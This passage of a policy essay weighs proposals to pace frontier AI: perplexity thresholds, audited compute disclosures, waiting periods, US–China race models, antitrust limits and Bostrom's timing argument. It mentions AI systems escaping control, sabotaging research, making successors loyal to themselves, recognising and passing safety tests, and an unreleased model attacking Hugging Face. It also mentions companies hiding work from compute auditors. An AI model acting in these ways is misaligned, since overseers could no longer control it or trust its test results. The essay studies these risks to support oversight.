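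The hardest problem is choosing the number. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier scores either. A perplexity limit can therefore stop developers at a precise point without anyone knowing whether that point is safe. The limit would need a wide margin, or other tests alongside it to catch what perplexity misses, which is probably why Pachocki mentions "other measurements".

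His proposal also does not specify what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, as Reuters observed in a report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). These gaps matter because developers can use perplexity only to decide when to stop. To start again, they would have to show that they could monitor the next model, which would require something very like a safety case.

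### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a further reason for such limits, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman wanted limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities grew.

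Altman and Brockman would keep a limit on capability even after researchers solved alignment, because people who can't follow what a system is doing can't meaningfully direct it, even if it is aligned. The argument from insufficient methods is different because it supports a limit only until alignment is solved. Someone might reply that a perfectly aligned system would explain itself or refuse to take decisions away from people, but people would have to trust that it was doing so because they could no longer check.

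For the first threshold, they make the more practical proposal that developers should show that people can still monitor their models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they regard perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

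Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the OpenAI essay with Amodei's. OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei would put the decision in law. The OpenAI essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if a company didn't. Without those details, the commitment never to build superintelligence unsafely depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what is safe, as do the thresholds in its existing framework.

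### Counting what companies do with their chips

The AI Futures Project would start with inputs. In November, its researchers proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the figures. The government or the companies themselves could then limit the share used to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this would work.

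A company would first log every job on its chips in a database. Each entry would give the number of GPU-hours used (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip), the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the entry would also point to the code and data. For a model answering questions, it would show which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output later went into training. If an AI agent started other jobs, the log would link them so that an auditor could follow a piece of research from one job to the next.

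The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and classify the work, using AI systems and human reviewers. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, preparing their data, testing new algorithms and running AI agents that help with any of these. A project that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact boundary matters less as long as a company can't use the other categories to make large gains in capability.

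Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its method, an error estimate and a description of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. A third-party auditor would verify this disclosure. It could begin in the framework that California's SB 53 already requires and later move into financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

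The table shows their example of a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

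A company could try to do capabilities work on computers that auditors can't see, or describe it as something else. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a determined effort to do this. With additional measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 per cent for capabilities work might be using 21 per cent. That would be a serious breach of a 15 per cent cap, but less than a third of the 66 per cent in the example.

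In August, the group had suggested minimum shares for permitted work instead. At least 70 per cent of compute might go to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research. Serving customers would let a company earn money from chips it can't use for research. Since officials would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 per cent. A company that used that share to build better models would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The publication rule might also push researchers towards less relevant safety work, because companies wouldn't want to use their secret production code in research they had to publish.

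### Limits with and without conditions

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes conditional from unconditional pacing. A conditional limit depends on some finding, such as a risk assessment or a capability test, so it might apply to one company but not another, or one week but not the next. An unconditional limit, such as a rule that no company may spend more than 10 per cent of its compute on AI research, applies regardless of such findings.

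An unconditional limit appeals to people who believe in a knowledge gap because enforcing it doesn't require the missing knowledge. An auditor has to find out from ordinary records what the chips were doing, which is difficult, but doesn't have to decide whether a model that behaves well is secretly dangerous. Such a limit is also harder to use against a disfavoured company, because the same percentage applies to every company. But it restrains careful companies as much as careless ones and gives no company credit for making its models safer.

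Lifland argues that conditional limits also need compute disclosure. If a company fails its safety assessment and has to stop training, somebody must check that it hasn't continued elsewhere. A rule that every research agent must have a monitor also achieves little if the company can run unmonitored agents on uncounted chips. Most proposals short of switching the chips off depend on knowing how many chips a company has and what they are doing. Disclosure is therefore useful even to people who disagree about compute caps, although it reveals commercially sensitive information.

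He also warns about a software overhang, the counterpart of the hardware overhang that worried critics of the 2023 pause. If a regulator postpones a company's training run but lets research continue, the company keeps finding better algorithms and can apply them all at once when the run begins. If algorithms triple the value of a given amount of compute each year, a six-week delay makes the run worth about 14 per cent more, and a one-year delay makes it worth three times as much. Capability may therefore jump suddenly when the delay ends. Thieves could also steal the unused algorithms in the meantime.

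A cap on research compute reduces this problem because it slows the search for better algorithms as well as training. It can't eliminate the problem, since people can still have ideas and may use compute more efficiently when they have less of it.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which AI systems may help with research, rather than how much compute the research may use. Amodei suggests that for the first 60 to 90 days, no company should use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't think this is possible yet but says it may be soon.

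Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which is shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. He said the company might extend its wait over time.

The AI Futures Project had suggested a longer delay of about nine months and listed two benefits besides a slower pace. AI systems would take longer to become able to sabotage AI research or make the next model loyal to themselves. The public would also probably get to use a model before it began to build its successors, which would give people outside the company some warning.

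Enforcing a waiting period requires much the same records as enforcing a compute cap. Auditors have to check that none of the company's research jobs use a restricted model, and that staff aren't getting the same help from a public version or another company's product. Anthropic's version is voluntary, so outsiders will depend on the company and its evaluators to confirm that it keeps to the 14-day wait.

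### How much time each measure might gain

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much these measures would delay dangerous AI. Larsen and Dean expect that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. Lifland made the other estimates.

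| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion | About a year |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
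| The same wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. The milestones also differ, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. But the gap between a year and three days is large enough to need an explanation.

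A six-week delay to pretraining holds up only one training run. Meanwhile, researchers continue to test algorithms and prepare data, and developers can keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning. Pretraining then benefits from what they have learned, so the new model arrives later but is better than it would have been, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true delay is a little longer than the modelled one, but still small.

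A waiting period for every new model slows the loop in which each AI system helps build the next. If a company produces a significantly better model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the best one out of research for about 8 per cent of the time. If better models arrive every month, the same wait keeps the best one out for nearly half the time, and a 75-day wait would leave researchers at least two models behind. The effect therefore grows as AI takes over more of the work, which is why the estimated delay is about twice as long for the later milestone. While people still do most of the research, the wait causes little delay because the previous model is nearly as useful as the newest one.

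A compute cap affects nearly everything from the first day. In Dean and Larsen's example, a 15 per cent cap would leave capabilities work with less than a quarter of the compute it had before. For as long as the cap lasted, the company would have fewer experiments, smaller training runs and fewer AI agents doing research. Research wouldn't necessarily slow fourfold, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, but the company couldn't escape the limit through a new model or clever scheduling.

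These estimates come from people who favour slowing down, and nobody has tested the model against a real cap or waiting period. The estimates depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research. There is some evidence that it already does. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI. If the feedback turns out to be weak, waiting periods will achieve even less than the table suggests, but they will also hold research back very little. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion can therefore accept them more easily than a compute cap, which would slow research whether or not AI was speeding it up.

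A delay can also be useful even if it doesn't postpone dangerous AI by much. According to Reuters, Amodei said the postponed pretraining run had allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If he is right, postponing dangerous AI by three days was a small part of the benefit. But Anthropic's staff knew how to fix these problems once they had found them. If no known method can align a superhuman system, researchers will need time while capability stays below the dangerous level, and an estimated delay of two or three days is discouraging.

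### Starting before the tests are ready

Westover and his colleagues would use a simple limit now and develop a better one while it is in force. Westover suggests barring companies from using AI models less than six months old for AI research, or any made after January 2026. Another option is to cap compute spending on AI research at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or at zero. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and alignment methods, and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Westover would then seek an international ban lasting until people know how to build powerful AI safely, or perhaps Plan A.

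This order makes sense if safety cases aren't yet reliable, because an input limit can begin without them. It helps less in deciding when the limit should end. If nobody can judge safety cases any better after a year, officials will face the same choice, with more pressure from companies whose chips have been doing other work. Larsen and Dean say that the year gained by their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that it should be used to set up something more durable.

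Lifland's reply to Amodei shows that the two sides now agree on much. Lifland supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and he likes waiting periods but wants them to be longer. He thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, but he still supports giving the government power to block models because he trusts companies less to weigh the public's interests against their own. Unlike Amodei, he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown rather than one or two.

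The AI Futures Project was still divided in August about when limits should begin. Its members were confident that aggressive limits would be right once AI could fully automate software engineering, and their median forecasts for that fell between 2027 and 2030. Some thought starting immediately would clearly be good, while others expected it to be neutral or only slightly beneficial. They all favoured an immediate trial of moderate limits and recommended a rule reserving 5 to 20 per cent of compute for published safety research.

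## Rival states, enforcement and the cost of delay

Many people who accept that known methods couldn't control a superhuman AI still oppose a cap on capability. Some expect China to keep developing more capable AI while the United States waits, or doubt that anyone could catch a country that cheated. Others think a long delay would lead to too many deaths. Most of these objections have reasonable replies, but the replies tend to be more convincing for a delay of months than for one of decades.

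### A race between two states

The usual argument about rivals is that each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to work out when that is true. Most of the seven researchers work at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two of them, including Anthony Aguirre, also belong to the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly the work of campaigners for a moratorium. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

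In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and advances more slowly than one that races. If a racing state reaches superintelligence first, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which ruins both states. The researchers base that figure loosely on surveys of AI experts. The best choice depends on four quantities.

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far one state is ahead of the other.
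- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control (*C*) compares that disaster with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. At *C* = 2, the disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) reduces the effect of a lead, or of extra speed, on who wins.

Let *s* be the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 if the winner paused and 0.85 if it raced. A state that wins gets *s* − (1 − *s*)*C* on average. A state that loses gets *s*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*)*C* on average, where *s* is its rival's probability of keeping control. If both states race or both pause, the leading state wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one state races, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

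If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.2, racing against a state that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. The table shows what one state can expect from each combination of choices under these assumptions.

| Choices | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1.5 | *C* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
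| It pauses, its rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

If losing control is only half as bad as winning is good (*C* = 0.5), each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would gain if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. At *C* = 1.5, each state does best by matching the other, as in Carlsmith's example of two rival countries. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust, because a pause will hold if each side expects the other to keep to it. At *C* = 3, which they call Safe Harmony, a state should pause even if its rival races. With these numbers, Preemption changes to Trust when *C* is about 0.76, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony when *C* is about 2.16.

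The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 73 per cent of the time when both states made the same choice, it does best to pause once *C* is above about 0.7, whatever its rival does. The trailing state keeps racing until *C* reaches about 1.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing state tries to overtake it, which is roughly what many Americans fear from China.

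The claim that rivals must race is true only for states that think losing control of AI would do fairly little harm compared with losing the race. People who expect superhuman AI to be very hard to control tend to see the race as a contest for "the privilege of killing everyone", according to a comment in *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong discussion. Governments may not share that view. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is rising, and point to opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed it. But their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since rescinded an executive order they also cite.

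The model may also make a pause look more attractive than it is. In the model, a state that pauses and then wins faces no risk, which assumes that researchers will solve alignment during the pause. If nobody knows how to do that, the pause must either last until somebody finds out or end with a risky launch. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the game is simplified. It has only one round and two players, and it ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. They expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

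### How far China would catch up

The objection about rival states is weak against most required safety methods. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander reviews the safety rules then under discussion, such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and finds them relatively cheap. The objection is stronger against a capability cap, which deliberately slows the leader down.

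In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked what would happen to Chinese AI if only the United States slowed down. It noted that several people, including Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, had described how the United States might pace development, but that nobody had combined their work with estimates of how much China relies on American progress.

The article estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. The research group Epoch compared the release dates of public models and found an average gap of about seven months. The author thinks the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

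The larger figure starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies close about half of this gap through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", because Chinese companies also benefit from published ideas, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper after a few months. The term comes from cycling, where riders save energy by staying close behind the leader.

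If China gains this much by following, slowing the leader also slows the follower. The author considers two kinds of US-only policy. Limits on compute, or on the use of AI in research, would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. If companies instead held back finished models for six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy for about as long, so the gap might hardly change. (That would not count as pacing, since the companies could keep improving their models internally.)

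IFP's figures imply that each doubling of compute adds roughly three months to the American lead, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and the underlying lead is 13 months. If American companies cut capabilities work from 66 to 15 per cent of their compute, close to the cut in Dean and Larsen's example, while Chinese companies changed nothing, the United States would lose a little more than two doublings and its underlying lead would fall to about 6 months. If Chinese companies still recovered half of the lead by following, the United States would stay about three months ahead, but if they still recovered six and a half months, the lead would be gone.

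The assumption of half is more plausible, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. But a lead of three months would leave little room for mistakes, and the estimate of China's dependence is based on scarce evidence that may be going out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, China will fall further behind whether or not the United States slows down, and delaying releases will deprive it of less. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will be enough on their own. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use it to write software still see its code and actions. One campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, many of them about software engineering, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

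Anthropic wants tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips, and measures against distillation, so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 rather than a close race. A larger lead would give American companies more time for safety work. In the KU Leuven model, states are most tempted to race when neither has a large lead, but a state that has fallen behind may keep racing after the leader pauses. Chip controls could therefore make an American pause safer without making a Chinese pause more likely.

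Even a perfectly protected 13-month lead over China would allow only about a year of delay. That would suit Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, but not Yudkowsky, who thought the work might take decades. A cap lasting decades would need China's agreement.

### Washington and Beijing

Neither government has agreed to slow down. The Associated Press reported in late September 2026 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". His administration has still acted against particular dangers. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to set up what amounts to a mandatory system for approving frontier models in advance.

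China may soon face the same decision. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, said in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. In July, Xi Jinping gave his most substantial speech on AI so far and committed China to open-source development. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing might let companies release such a model freely, restrict access to it or nationalise AI development. It also raises the question of whether Beijing has any way to detect a dangerous model before a company publishes it for anyone to download. If Beijing doesn't, a Chinese government that wanted a cap would first have to build the means to enforce one at home.

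The United States and China may not be racing for the same thing. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that calling it a race oversimplifies their aims. Private investment drives American AI, which leads in large models that can act for their users, while state planning drives Chinese AI, which leads in physical uses such as robots. If Chinese leaders mainly want useful machines and a self-sufficient chip industry, they may care less about building the first superintelligence than Americans assume. In the KU Leuven model, a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain.

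Axios reported that after a September summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the latter simply an AI dialogue. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Scher and colleagues suggested as an early step towards their treaty. It helps the two governments deal with an accident, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

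### What a rival can see

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Building enough missiles to change the balance took years, so a country that cheated would probably have been caught before it gained much. The speed at which AI improves itself is much harder to see from outside. A better training method may be a short piece of code, and a company can use a new model in its own research for months before anyone else knows it exists.

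Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show why this secrecy matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed, from a complete stop to an all-out race, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is high, self-interested firms will pace themselves without government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

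They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when safety improves slowly. In the simplest version of the model, two level firms that have just reached the safety limit both do better by pacing than by racing for ever if

*h* > (1 − *g*) × *k*.

Here *h* is the yearly rate of disaster once AI is ahead of safety, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, and *k* is the yearly growth in profits if both firms race. Suppose *k* is 20 per cent. If safety advances at half of top speed, pacing is in a firm's interest when the risk is above 10 per cent a year. If safety advances at only a tenth of top speed, the threshold rises to 18 per cent, because pacing then means almost stopping. A large knowledge gap therefore makes a limit more necessary but also makes companies less willing to accept one voluntarily. Firms that cared about the harm to everyone else, as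 well as their own lost profits, would pace at lower levels of risk.

Hidden progress weakens cooperation further. If a firm's internal models become visible only when it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer the response takes, the more attractive cheating becomes. Suppose a rival discovers a breach after three months. At today's speed, the cheater gains three months of progress. If AI made research four times as fast, it would gain a year's worth, which is more than China's present gap with the United States.

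This part of the model probably understates the danger, because it assumes that hidden AI models carry no risk until they are released, yet one of the AI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

Inspectors can still see the chips, and with compute logs and joint inspections like those in the MIRI treaty, they can put an upper bound on how far a country's AI could have advanced in secret. They can't tell how fast it is improving. Inside one country, evaluators with access to a company's internal models can see much more. Two hostile governments are unlikely to give each other that access, so a cap is easier to check among American companies than between the United States and China.

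### Antitrust law and the missing statute

American companies might prefer to agree on a limit among themselves, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. An agreement among several AI companies to develop their models more slowly could count as restricting output, like an agreement among oil producers to pump less.

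Courts judge such agreements in two ways. They treat some, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge others under the more lenient "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight expects the legality of a pacing agreement to depend on which approach a court takes. If the court saw only a bare restriction on output, even a compelling safety reason would be unlikely to save the agreement.

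In a similar case in 1978, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, saying that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could say that the danger from AI is far greater, but they would be asking for an exception that the engineers didn't get.

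Companies also face less antitrust risk if they agree to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, though Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial. A promise to do less research fits the act poorly. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, or admit outside evaluators without a deal with its competitors. Amodei recognised the problem in his September essay and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

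A mandatory cap would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey a law aren't making a private agreement. But none of the American laws described earlier lets officials cap a model's capabilities, and a president generally needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose such a limit on private companies. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, either to set the cap or to protect companies that agreed to one. Either would take time, which is one reason to start before anyone is sure a cap is necessary.

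### Who would profit from a limit

Under antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to slow down is suspect because they may simply want to protect their profits. Critics of AI regulation have the same suspicion and warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. Fudenberg and Koh cite more recent warnings that government intervention in AI could mainly protect the leading companies.

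A cap could help the leading companies. If nobody may build anything better than today's best models, the companies that own those models can keep selling them without fear of a stronger newcomer. A percentage cap on research compute also favours large companies. Under a 15 per cent cap, a company with a million chips may use 150,000 of them to improve its models, while a start-up with 20,000 may use only 3,000, even if it has no customers and would rather use all its chips for research.

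However, a cap set at the frontier stops the leading companies first and lets everyone else catch up. A licence with expensive paperwork favours large companies, which can afford more lawyers. The charge that regulation protects large companies therefore applies more strongly to many method mandates than to a simple ceiling. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies from a percentage cap, or let smaller developers train models up to the level the leaders have already reached. A company may profit from a warning that is true, so knowing who benefits from a rule doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Many people who want a cap, including Yudkowsky, also have no AI company to protect.

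Another alternative is to address specific risks, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA to prevent biological attacks or helping hospitals and power companies fix software flaws before hackers find them. These measures would help even if superintelligence never arrived, and they don't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous. They work best against misuse, where officials know what an attacker needs. They do much less against a system that could devise methods its makers haven't considered, so they complement a cap more than they replace it.

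### Lives lost by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case that delay would do serious harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and eventually dying of the disease.

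His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, building it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

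That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but the more realistic choice is when to build it. Waiting another year allows time for safety research but exposes everyone to another year of ordinary mortality, which Bostrom sets at one in 40. On his basic assumptions, another year is worthwhile if the risk *x* falls during that year by more than

(1 − *x*) ÷ 40 − 1 ÷ 1,400.

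| Risk if launched today | Fall in risk needed to justify another year |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 30% | 1.7 percentage points |
| 60% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.2 percentage points |

A higher risk justifies a longer wait because people give up less by postponing a launch that would probably kill them. If the risk starts at 30 per cent and falls by about a tenth of its current value each year, the best time to launch is a little over four years away, when the risk would still be about 19 per cent. At that starting risk, Bostrom's calculation requires a faster fall in risk to justify waiting than Carlsmith's does. Carlsmith's gives more weight to future generations, and the fall it requires is at most 1 percentage point a year.

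Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people care less about the distant future, or value each extra century less than the one before, they should usually wait longer. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if the sick and poor deserve priority. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive during that pause, when researchers can study the real system, but he warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

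Bostrom differs most from MIRI in his assumption about the final pause. Yudkowsky worries that an AGI might deceive its makers or escape while they study it. Bostrom's version with safety tests assumes that a dangerous system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 90 per cent chance of causing catastrophe would pass only one test in ten. A system that recognised the tests could pass nearly all of them, and the final pause might then make people more confident without making them safer. But if Bostrom is right that the most useful research needs a real AGI, a cap set well below that level would delay that research as well as the danger.

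He also considers the possibility that medicine improves without superintelligence. If ordinary deaths fell sharply, a much longer delay would be reasonable, perhaps 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, although it could change the answer more than many of the factors he models in detail. A cap that still allowed specialised medical AI, as the MIRI treaty would, might bring some of these cures without the greater danger.

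In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the support for faster development in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and says he would like to reach 65 without being killed by AI, so he objects partly on behalf of the living people whose interests Bostrom considers. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote its calculation as a case for acceleration, although it leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that the interests of existing people are only one part of ethics, and that he would not endorse this view after taking everything into account.

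Even existing people have different interests. Someone with ten years left to live loses much more by waiting than a healthy 20-year-old. A parent might refuse a gamble that lengthened their own expected life but could kill their children. A government that decides for everyone can't satisfy them all, and nothing in the calculation justifies letting the people most willing to take the risk decide for the rest.

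Concern for future generations mostly strengthens the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from existing, but it doesn't support waiting for ever. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, so a delay leaves humanity exposed to those threats for longer. Delay tends to reduce the total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats combined, and most supporters of a cap think that it is, by a wide margin.

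### Whether anyone should stop alone

If a global cap is desirable but unlikely, people still have to decide what to do without one. Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but has argued against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, SURA's supporters believe that companies worried about alignment should stop even if others continue, that their employees should resign, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals don't.

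By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on companies solving alignment during a race. On this view, people who care about alignment can help by working inside the leading companies. If they all leave to make a pause more likely, they make a race, which is the likelier outcome, more dangerous. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent. He thinks a very good version of the plan without a global pause would have at least a 90 per cent chance of working, though he expects the real version to be worse.

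Mowshowitz accepts that people should work for a pause while preparing for its failure, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Resignations also draw public attention to the danger, which he thinks obviously helps to some extent. Even if it would be harmful for every careful employee to leave, he says, a few more departures might improve the chances of survival with or without a pause. He also disputes Alexander's impression that rationalists and effective altruists broadly support stopping unilaterally.

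Their disagreement depends partly on how far known methods fall short, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival. Without a pause, suppose the chance of survival is 75 per cent if careful people stay at AI companies and 60 per cent if they leave. Leaving is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause by at least 45 percentage points, which is hard to believe. But if the chance of survival without a pause is only 10 per cent when careful people stay and 5 per cent when they leave, leaving has to raise the chance of a pause by only about 5 points. Resigning can therefore be reasonable for someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, even though staying is reasonable on Alexander's estimates.

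Companies could also promise to stop if the others do. In March 2026, the campaign group StopTheRace.ai planned a protest to ask AI companies for this commitment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like it in principle, and Anthropic had expressed interest without making an explicit commitment. Alexander called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. A company that makes such a promise gives up almost nothing while its rivals continue, and in a Trust world the promise could be enough to start a pause. A court might see the promise as an invitation to restrict output, so companies would be wise to make it to a government rather than to one another.
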